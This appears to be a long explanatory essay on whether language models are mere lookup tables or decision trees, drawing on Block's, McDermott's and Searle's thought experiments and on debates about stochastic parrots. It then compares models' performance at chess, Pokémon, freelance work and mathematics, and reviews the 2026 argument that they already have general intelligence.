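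The phrase "predicts the next word" describes the form of a language model's output and the goal of the first stage of its training. It leaves out the later training on rewards and how far ahead a model calculates when choosing a word. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted one word at a time when it wrote "His hunger was like a", but features for the later word "rabbit" had already helped to choose "like". Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, a process that is simple in principle but produces very complicated organisms. Knowing the goal of training doesn't explain how a model works, just as knowing that evolution favours animals that reproduce doesn't explain how an eye works.

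Lin also considers it a mistake to treat a language model as a mind with beliefs and feelings because it writes fluently in the first person, a style that companies encourage through training. Finding a representation of a game board or a planned rhyme inside a network is evidence about that skill, but it doesn't show that the network understands things as people do. The planetary transformer made excellent predictions without learning the general law behind them.

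## Whether a language model is a giant decision tree or lookup table

A network that predicts the motion of planets well without learning the law of gravity seems rather like a student who has memorised the answers. Some people think the same of language models, and say that a chatbot is just an enormous decision tree or lookup table that differs from a scripted game character only in size. A lookup table is a stored list that pairs every possible input with an output, with no computation in between. We can check with simple arithmetic whether a language model could literally be one.

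### The size of the table

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is about 15 English words. Each of the 20 places can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the table needs this many entries:

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could hold one entry, a table of every possible 20-token prompt would need the atoms of about 95 trillion universes. People often give models whole documents, which are much longer than 20 tokens.

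The largest public model that Maar and colleagues tested for rhyme planning has 32 billion parameters. There are about 3 × 10⁸³ possible prompts for each parameter, so the model can't store a separate answer for each prompt.

Almost all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. But even if only ten tokens make sense at each place, there are still 10²⁰ sensible prompts, or about 3 billion for each parameter. Training can't have covered them either, because ten trillion tokens of text contain at most ten trillion different stretches of 20 tokens, which is one in ten million of the sensible prompts.

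A language model therefore has to generalise, which means handling cases that nobody wrote in and that it never saw in training. The calculation shows only that a model can't be a complete table. It doesn't show how well the model generalises, since a program that answers "yes" to everything is small too. Models can still memorise some passages, and they can recite well-known texts word for word.

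### Tables of word counts

Engineers have built language models that were lookup tables. An n-gram model counts how often each word followed each short run of words in its training text, then converts the counts to probabilities. Suppose the training text is "The guard opened the gate. The king opened the letter. The guard closed the door." and the model has to continue "The guard opened the".

| Words the model looks up | What followed them in the text | Prediction |
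|---|---|---|
| the | guard (twice), gate, king, letter, door | guard, with probability 1/3 |
| opened the | gate, letter | gate or letter, 1/2 each |
| guard opened the | gate | gate, with probability 1 |

With one word of context, the most probable sentence is "The guard opened the guard". Longer contexts give better predictions, but they are less likely to appear in the text. If the prompt is "The guard unlocked the", the table has no entry for "unlocked the", because "unlocked" isn't in the text. Engineers usually made the model fall back on a shorter context. Here that is "the", so the model predicts "guard" again. They also gave small made-up counts to combinations that had never occurred.

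More text fills some of the gaps, but the number of possible entries grows much faster as the sequences get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. N-gram models therefore rarely used more than the previous few words.

The n-gram table treats "opened" and "unlocked" as unrelated entries. In a neural language model, training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. What the model learns from sentences with "opened" then also affects its predictions for sentences with "unlocked", so it can continue a sentence that appears nowhere in its training text.

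Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend a subtler version of the lookup-table view. They describe a language model's writing as a random walk on a graph. Each point is a token, and the model steps from one point to the next according to learned probabilities. On their account, nothing in the graph corresponds to a concept or to truth, the model produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones, and a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops.

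If the probabilities on the connections never changed, this would be an n-gram model with one word of context, and it could write that the guard opened the guard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues avoid this by letting the probabilities depend on the whole text so far. Storing a separate set of probabilities for every possible text would take an impossibly large table, so a language model calculates them as it needs them. Describing the process as a random walk doesn't explain how it does this. Othello-GPT also took a random walk through tokens in this sense, but it used a representation of the board to calculate the probabilities for each step. A person typing a letter also produces one word after another, with some words more likely than others.

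Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case about the last stage, where the software picks a token. Changing the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens only changes the probabilities and doesn't check whether a statement is true.

### Rewriting a neural network as a decision tree

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) proves that a large class of neural networks can be converted into decision trees that give exactly the same outputs. The proof starts with neurons that calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply to it a function whose graph is made of straight pieces, such as one that replaces negative results with zero.

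Suppose a network with two such neurons calculates how alarmed a guard is from the noise the player makes and the light on the player, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Neuron A calculates noise + light − 6, and neuron B calculates noise − light. Each outputs zero if its result is negative. The guard's alarm is A + 2B.

Each neuron amounts to a yes/no test, because its result is either above zero or it isn't. Once we know both answers, a single formula gives the alarm:

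| Is noise + light more than 6? | Is noise more than light? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 × noise − light − 6 |
| Yes | No | noise + light − 6 |
| No | Yes | 2 × noise − 2 × light |
| No | No | 0 |

If the noise is 5 and the light is 3, neuron A gives 2 and neuron B gives 2, so the alarm is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. In the tree, the answer to both questions is yes, and the formula for that branch gives 15 − 3 − 6 = 6. The network and the tree give the same result for every input. In a deeper network, the tests in later layers depend on the answers to earlier ones, but along any one branch each test still uses a weighted sum of the original inputs.

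Every additional neuron can double the number of endings, so a network with *d* neurons can have 2ᵈ. A first layer of 64 neurons already gives 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion branches, which Aytekin calls intractable. Some branches require contradictory conditions, though, and can be removed. He trained a tiny network to calculate y = x², and its tree had 16 endings, of which only 5 were possible. The tree showed that the network approximated the curve with five straight pieces, and that it had missed the curve's symmetry, because the pieces on the left didn't mirror those on the right.

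For larger networks, the full tree would take too long to build. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an earlier conversion method would take about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for a network with 10,000 neurons. The paper's own method would take between 3 and 30 minutes, because it builds only the branches that the available data reach. The resulting tree is incomplete, so when a new input needs a missing branch, the original network has to supply it.

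This result also doesn't carry over neatly to language models. Monke and colleagues note that the conversion is exact only if the network's functions consist of straight pieces. Attention uses softmax, a curved function that *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines with exponentials. Aytekin's proof doesn't cover attention. It does extend to neurons with curved functions by treating a curve as infinitely many straight pieces, but then even one neuron needs an infinitely wide tree. He concedes that this result might not be useful.

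An easier way to get a finite tree for a language model uses the limits on its vocabulary and input length. In principle, one could write a tree that tests the first token, then the second, and so on. This tree is the lookup table in another form, and it is just as impossible to build. The same method works for any program with a limited number of inputs, including a chess engine or tax software, so it doesn't distinguish language models from these other programs.

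### Why the tree is unlike a character's script

A designer who writes a decision tree for a guard chooses every test and ending, and can change one ending without affecting the others. In a trained network, the endings share parameters. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, show that this sharing lets *M* neurons represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings. In the example above, changing the 6 in neuron A to a 7 changes two of the four formulas and one of the tests. In a large network, a single adjustment can change an enormous number of endings, including many that no training example reached. This is how a network can generalise, though sharing parameters doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

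The tests are also harder to read. An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time (Kumar, 2026, *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*). For example, a game character's tree might test whether the player is within ten metres. The tests in a tree derived from a network combine all the inputs in a weighted sum. Monke and colleagues, who wanted to make networks easier to explain, found the resulting trees too complex to understand and had to summarise them by calculating how much each input mattered.

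Some neural networks are therefore decision trees in the sense that a tree can give the same outputs. This doesn't mean that anyone wrote the tree or can read it. A language model that was literally a decision tree could still do everything it does now, so we can't judge how capable it is from that label.

### Block's table of conversations

Nobody can build the complete table, but philosophers have long used it to argue about what intelligence is. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, mentioned the idea in passing in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gave the full argument in 1981. It argued against a definition, based on Turing's conversation test, of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

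Block asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour, which is a very large but finite number. A team of programmers stores the ones in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In another version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to everything the judge could type. This tree is like a game's dialogue tree, except that the player can type anything and the branches never rejoin.

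The machine meets the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant, but he only repeats the grandmasters' moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

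This conclusion allows a machine to be intelligent without working like a human. Block says that Martians whose minds worked differently from ours could still be intelligent, and that denying this would be "crude human chauvinism". He also considers the objection that, by his argument, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

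A language model resembles Block's machine when it recites a passage it memorised. But nobody wrote most of its replies in advance, and if it makes a new pun, perhaps no programmer thought of it. Block's argument therefore gives no reason to call a language model unintelligent unless the model works like his machine, and no reason to call one intelligent either. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs, but admits he can't say much about what that richness is.

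### Could the table itself be intelligent?

Drew McDermott, who had defended Deep Blue against the charge of blind search, also attacked Block's argument. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he first estimated the size of the tree. He let the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common words, which allows about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ different inputs. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than an atom), so not even the first step of the conversation would fit. With 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree has about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ nodes. McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, a multiplication error that doesn't affect his argument.

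The table would also have to store the timing of each reply. Otherwise, the judge would notice that Aunt Bertha does a long division as quickly as an addition.

Block knew that the machine was physically impossible, or nearly so. He imagined storing it in a part of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, with electron-sized creatures doing the recording. McDermott asks who would have written the table. If people or tiny creatures acted out every conversation, it would be a record of their thinking. Alternatively, somebody could write an intelligent program and then automatically convert it into a table by calculating all its answers in advance. Programmers often speed up software by calculating some results beforehand. McDermott argues that the table is then only an optimised version of the program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should also credit the table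 with them.

McDermott's argument shows that a table needn't be a mere trick, because producing it might take as much intelligence as the conversations display. His argument that the finished table is intelligent is less convincing. A printed table of logarithms comes from calculation, but we don't say that the book calculates. McDermott also assumes that a program could be intelligent. A language model calculates its answers when someone asks, so whether it is intelligent doesn't depend on McDermott being right about tables.

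### Maudlin's objection to judging by behaviour

Block's table came up again in early 2026, after an article in Nature argued that current language models already have general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in a comment on the Daily Nous blog post about the article, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that doing the cognitive tasks people do isn't enough for a system to have general intelligence. He wrote that a large enough lookup table could handle any task that involves typing, but only the people who programmed it would be intelligent.

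The usual reply is that we judge other people by their behaviour, so it would be biased to demand more of a machine. Maudlin answers that we also know something about how other people produce their behaviour. We know what we do when we think, and we have good reason to believe other humans do something similar. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, he thinks it reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from a computer's.

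Maudlin agrees that the table would be too large for the visible universe, but calls this beside the point because the example only has to show that good answers don't logically require intelligence. He says it is then an open question how large an unintelligent system must be to give good answers, and that language models prove it can be much smaller than the universe.

The table establishes the logical point, at least for people who share Block's judgement that it isn't intelligent. But Maudlin's remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. The size of the table also matters more than he allows. He describes the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which should use all the available information, including the fact that nobody can build the table. So if a real machine answers a wide range of new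 questions well, we can rule out a complete table as the explanation. Other unintelligent explanations may remain, but Maudlin would have to describe one that fits what researchers find inside the models.

Block and Maudlin think that how a machine produces its answers matters, so they have reason to care about experiments that examine a model's activations. Cameron Buckner, another commenter on the post, similarly noted that researchers can change a model's activations to test whether it follows something like an algorithm.

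### Searle's room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* argues that running a program of any kind can't be enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He copies out the symbols the rules specify and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of the conversation. He argues that a computer does nothing more than follow such rules.

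Block's argument applies to a machine that only looks up answers, whereas Searle's applies to every program. If Searle is right, a language model doesn't understand Chinese, but neither would a program that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker. So his argument doesn't distinguish language models from better programs that might come later. It also doesn't imply that language models will fail at any task, because the thought experiment assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect.

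A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics reply that he would then be running a second system that understands it, even though he doesn't. There is no agreed test that would settle this.

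The room would also be more complex than it seems. To run a language model with 32 billion parameters by hand, Searle would need roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. At one multiplication a second, a single token would take about 1,000 years. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about principle. But our feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese may come partly from picturing a man leafing through a rulebook, which involves far less computation.

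### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, with some randomness ("stochastic" means random) and without reference to meaning. They argued that its text doesn't come from an intention to communicate or from a model of the world or the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users did.

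The description fits an n-gram model very well. It is harder to defend for larger networks, because it combines claims that need different evidence. Researchers can test whether a network has a model of the world, and Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences doesn't rule one out. The planetary transformer is a reason not to assume that a chatbot has a reliable model of everything it writes about.

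The claim that a language model can't represent its readers has a similar problem. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that a model could learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write. Training on human feedback makes this more plausible, because it rewards the model for giving people what they prefer. They describe this as a possibility and don't measure whether it happens. But Bender and Gebru's team needs to show that it can't happen, and the way these models are trained doesn't prove that.

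The claim about intention is harder to test. A person who says "It's raining" usually wants the listener to know something, but nothing in training requires a model to want anything. Whether a model has intentions anyway depends on what we mean by the word.

### Arguments from failures

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine two general ways of arguing that language models have no mental states, one of which is based on the models' failures. If a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect that the student memorised the answers. Critics similarly suspect memorisation when a model solves a well-known problem but fails a slightly altered version.

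In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died instead. We would expect this if a model had stored the answer and was matching the new question to the old one.

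Grzankowski and colleagues answer that people make similar mistakes. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. We conclude that they answered too quickly, not that they can't think. Some failures also have little to do with reasoning. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters.

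These replies show that one failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Failures still matter, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks one. The altered riddle is good evidence that the model had memorised the answer to the original. To find out how much of its other work is memorised, researchers need questions that differ enough from the training data, but they have no agreed rule for how different is enough. Li and colleagues could keep some Othello games out of the training data, but outsiders can't usually do this with a commercial model because companies keep training data secret.

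### Arguments from how models are made

The other kind of argument that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss starts from a model's training or mechanism and holds that a model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, so we don't need to credit it with reasoning or beliefs. They reply that a mechanical explanation and one that refers to reasoning or beliefs can both be true. A neuroscientist can explain why someone raised an arm by describing nerve signals, and the person may still have raised it to vote. Likewise, a model that predicts the token after "2 + 2 =" may be remembering the answer or adding, and "predicts the next token" describes both.

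They also object that such explanations fit any output. Whether a model solves a problem or fails it, someone can say afterwards that it was only predicting tokens. To be useful, the explanation has to be specific enough for researchers to test, for example that the model matches surface patterns and will fail when the wording changes.

This is a strong reply to the word "only", but it doesn't show that language models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we may credit a model with beliefs and desires only in a thin sense, such as having internal states that represent something and affect what it does. They count people's widespread tendency to see minds in chatbots as evidence for this view, though other findings can overturn that evidence. It seems weak, since people had the same impression of ELIZA, whose rules were simple enough to read.

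Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about consciousness, where they think an argument from training may succeed. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their feelings, which may be enough to explain why a model writes such descriptions too. So a chatbot's statement that it is lonely is not good evidence that it feels anything.

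## How language models perform beside game programs

Anyone can score the chess a chatbot plays or the work it produces, but what it says about its feelings is hard to check. Scores can measure how well a program does one kind of task (depth) and how many kinds it can do (breadth).

### Chess

In June 2025, Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 cartridge for the Atari 2600 console. ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, lost on the easiest level. Time Extension's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Lost A Game Of Chess Against The 48-Year-Old Atari 2600* (2025) quotes Caruso as saying that it mistook rooks for bishops and kept losing track of the pieces. The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* adds that it still gave solid advice and explained tactics. The Atari's chip ran at only 1.19 MHz, but its program stored the board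 and updated it after every move, while GPT-4o had to work out the position from the conversation each time.

Some critics objected to Caruso's comparison because only one of the programs was built for chess. A single informal match is also weak evidence. But language models played badly in more careful tests that year too. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* describes a three-day tournament in August between eight language models on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, according to Chessdom. The models received the game as text and had no tools, so they couldn't consult a chess engine, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the quality of play "woeful".

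Games against engines show the gap more clearly than games between language models. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested several models against Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The best, o3 on its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of about 758, slightly above average. Doroshenko reports in a newsletter that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in the project's ranking in April 2026 with 1511. GPT-5, the previous leader, had 1087.

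Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against eight engines and converted the results to the scale of the website Lichess:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen, a language model joined to Leela's network | 2697 |
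| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2201 here but 1511 in the April ranking, so we can't compare ratings from different tests directly. In this table, it is 786 points behind Leela's network. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(786/400)), or about 0.011 points per game, which is roughly one point in 90 games. Google and OpenAI have released newer models, which may do better.

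Bhaskar and colleagues also counted mistakes, meaning moves that lowered the expected win rate by 10% or more compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 89% of 1,000 positions from human games. At that rate, it would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game, and a strong engine may need only one to win.

Queen owes much of its strength to Leela's chess network, which is built into it. A small language model writes Queen's text and uses attention to read the network's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues first taught the model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. Then, in each of seven training rounds, it picked three promising moves in a position and explained the positions they led to. Another language model merged the explanations into one, and Queen learned to write the merged version straight away. Its rating rose from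 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, by imitating its own search.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the language model rates only 514 without the engine, which makes the contrast look bigger than it was. The researchers removed Leela's network before the seven rounds, when the full model was rated 1782, and they assigned 514 to models that lost all 32 games. A version that kept Leela's network but skipped the questions about the board was also rated 514, so the language model needed both the chess network and training in how to read it. Unlike Stockfish, it can explain its moves in words.

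Language models might do better on chess positions that were in their training data, so the research group Epoch AI generated 100 puzzles that appear nowhere else. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports that leading models all solved fewer than 40% of them at the test's release in December 2025. Five human players, most of them strong, each tried a sample of 20 and solved between 40% and 75%.

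Google DeepMind, which set up the Kaggle tournaments, added newer models to its chess ranking in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top places. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", as humans do, whereas Stockfish evaluates millions of positions a second. Kelly's evidence is that the models' written reasoning mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This is suggestive, but a model's explanation can differ from what it calculates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 in one way and described another.

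### Pokémon and other long games

A chess game has at most a few hundred moves, whereas finishing a Pokémon game takes thousands of button presses. In these role-playing games, the player explores towns and caves while collecting creatures and training them to fight. In 2025, hobbyists and companies began to broadcast language models playing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*.

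Much of a model's result depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. A harness may only pass on screenshots and press buttons, or it may also supply maps, navigation help and information from the game's memory. A navigation aid finds routes for the model, roughly as A* does for a soldier in F.E.A.R. According to *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, these additions make up for weaknesses such as poor long-term memory. Even seeing the game is hard for a language model, because it first has to understand what the pixels mean, as the games researcher Julian Togelius says in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*.

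Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, whereas its earlier models had needed a complex harness. The blogger qingze notes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts. But the result is a large improvement on those from VideoGameBench, a research test that also gave models only screenshots and buttons, in which the best models completed 0.48% of the games.

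EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports two results for one OpenAI model on the same test. The results differ because the model was run with different software around it. As with GeneGPT and its databases, such a score measures the model and its software together.

Language models have also improved quickly at card and strategy games. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower. Simon Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that by October 2026, leading models won more than 90% of games on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest, though they could barely win a few months earlier.

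Epoch AI also tests models on a long board game, one segment of which takes an experienced person two to four hours. In its early experiments, the models scored well below an expert, and their scores stayed roughly flat however often they played, whereas a person would normally improve with practice. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, leading models have done better on average than the median human and have occasionally matched the top players. These results don't show that newer models learn more from their own games.

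*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each language model an hour to program a bot for the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots. An hour is a severe limit, but the models that practised most against strong opponents generally scored highest.

A program can also combine a language model with the kind of search that chess engines use. *PokéChamp* puts one inside a minimax search for Pokémon battles, where it suggests moves, predicts the opponent's replies and evaluates the resulting positions. To evaluate positions, Shannon's chess program needed a hand-written formula and AlphaZero needed millions of training games, while the language model in *PokéChamp* had no extra training on Pokémon.

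### Work outside games

Stockfish would beat any of these language models at chess, but it can't read a customer's email. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. A Pac-Man ghost or a chess engine would score zero because it can't take in the instructions.

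With a score of 41.3%, the agent still fell short on almost six projects in ten. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. An agent may match a freelancer on a fair share of separate projects and still fall short of what an employer expects.

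Outside games, language models can do advanced mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by their AI of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

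The theorem compares the determinant and the permanent, two ways of getting a single number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger grid, the permanent is the sum of every product that takes one number from each row and each column, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. A grid of 20 rows and 20 columns has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in several thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, so the number of steps must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

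Both companies also released their proofs in a form that Lean can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed logical rules. A language model can therefore make many mistakes and still produce a proof that people can rely on, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. Pairing a language model with Lean combines a learned program with a handwritten one, and the strongest chess programs also combine learned and handwritten parts.

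Most work has no such checker, so the models' unreliability matters more there. In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right on every repeated try and every slightly different version of a question, the average fell to 86%.

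Small error rates add up in this way even if a model never gets worse at anything. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each version correctly would get five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). An agent that must get fifty steps in a row right is therefore much less reliable than its score on single questions suggests.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. The paper argues that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. A common word for this unevenness is "jagged", as in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review. A person who could prove VP ≠ VNP would very rarely fail an easy question about a picture. Scripted characters and chess engines are much narrower but more predictable;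 a ghost in Pac-Man, for example, always follows its rule.

### The argument that this is general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that language models already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They add that there is no sharp line between having it and lacking it, but that some cases are clear. Humans have it, and a pocket calculator doesn't, although it is far better than any human at arithmetic.

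The calculator has depth without breadth, and by this reasoning so do Deep Blue and AlphaZero. Chen and colleagues require both depth and breadth. In an article for their university, Johnson explains that they mean strong performance in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either. A system also doesn't have to work like a human brain or be better than people at everything, which would be superintelligence.

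They then argue that we should treat machines as we treat other people. We don't look inside someone's head to check that they understand. We infer it from what they do, and our confidence grows as the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues sort that evidence into three levels:

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
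| Superhuman | Revolutionary discoveries |

They thought the best models of early 2026 had reached the expert level. They don't require the superhuman level, because few humans reach it. The proof of VP ≠ VNP came nine months later. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", which puts it near the top level in at least one field.

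Chen and colleagues think that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They agree that language models don't set themselves goals as humans do, and that even coding agents usually wait for someone to give them a task. But they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives accurate answers only when people ask it something.

They make a similar reply to the claim that general intelligence requires a body. We would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him less intelligent.

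### Replies to Chen and colleagues

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, who had helped develop the random-walk account of language models. The three say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. Early definitions stressed flexibility and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and they think high scores on known tests are poor evidence of either. Companies may train models on the tests themselves or on similar questions, so a model can do well on a test and then get worse when conditions change slightly. They say this has happened with medical models.

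Marcus and his co-authors also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could do so with photographs they had never seen. We wouldn't conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Marcus and his co-authors then describe a comparison in which language models and humans often reached the same verdicts about how reliable news sources were. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

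This comparison is the strongest part of the reply because it identifies a difference that matters in practice and that a count of right answers would miss. The pigeons are less of a problem for Chen and colleagues, who require a system to do well at many unrelated things. A pigeon that could also prove theorems and write programs would be much harder to dismiss.

Another part of the reply is now out of date. It dismisses AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of them had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to VP ≠ VNP. The reply also objects that the models mostly search through and recombine existing techniques, which is harder to assess because human mathematicians do a lot of this too.

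In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation. But people designed language models, and we know they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and that showing a machine had general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

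Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but it is difficult to see how any machine could pass this test, because everything a computer does can be fully explained by its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, humans would fail the test too. McDermott's defence of Deep Blue against the charge of blind search also applies here.

Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous focused on the replies about goals and bodies. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and adapt as it pursues them, and he thinks Chen and colleagues merely assert the opposite. The oracle example doesn't help them much, because Block's table of conversations would also give good answers whenever someone asks. Anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent will want to know how the oracle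 gets its answers.

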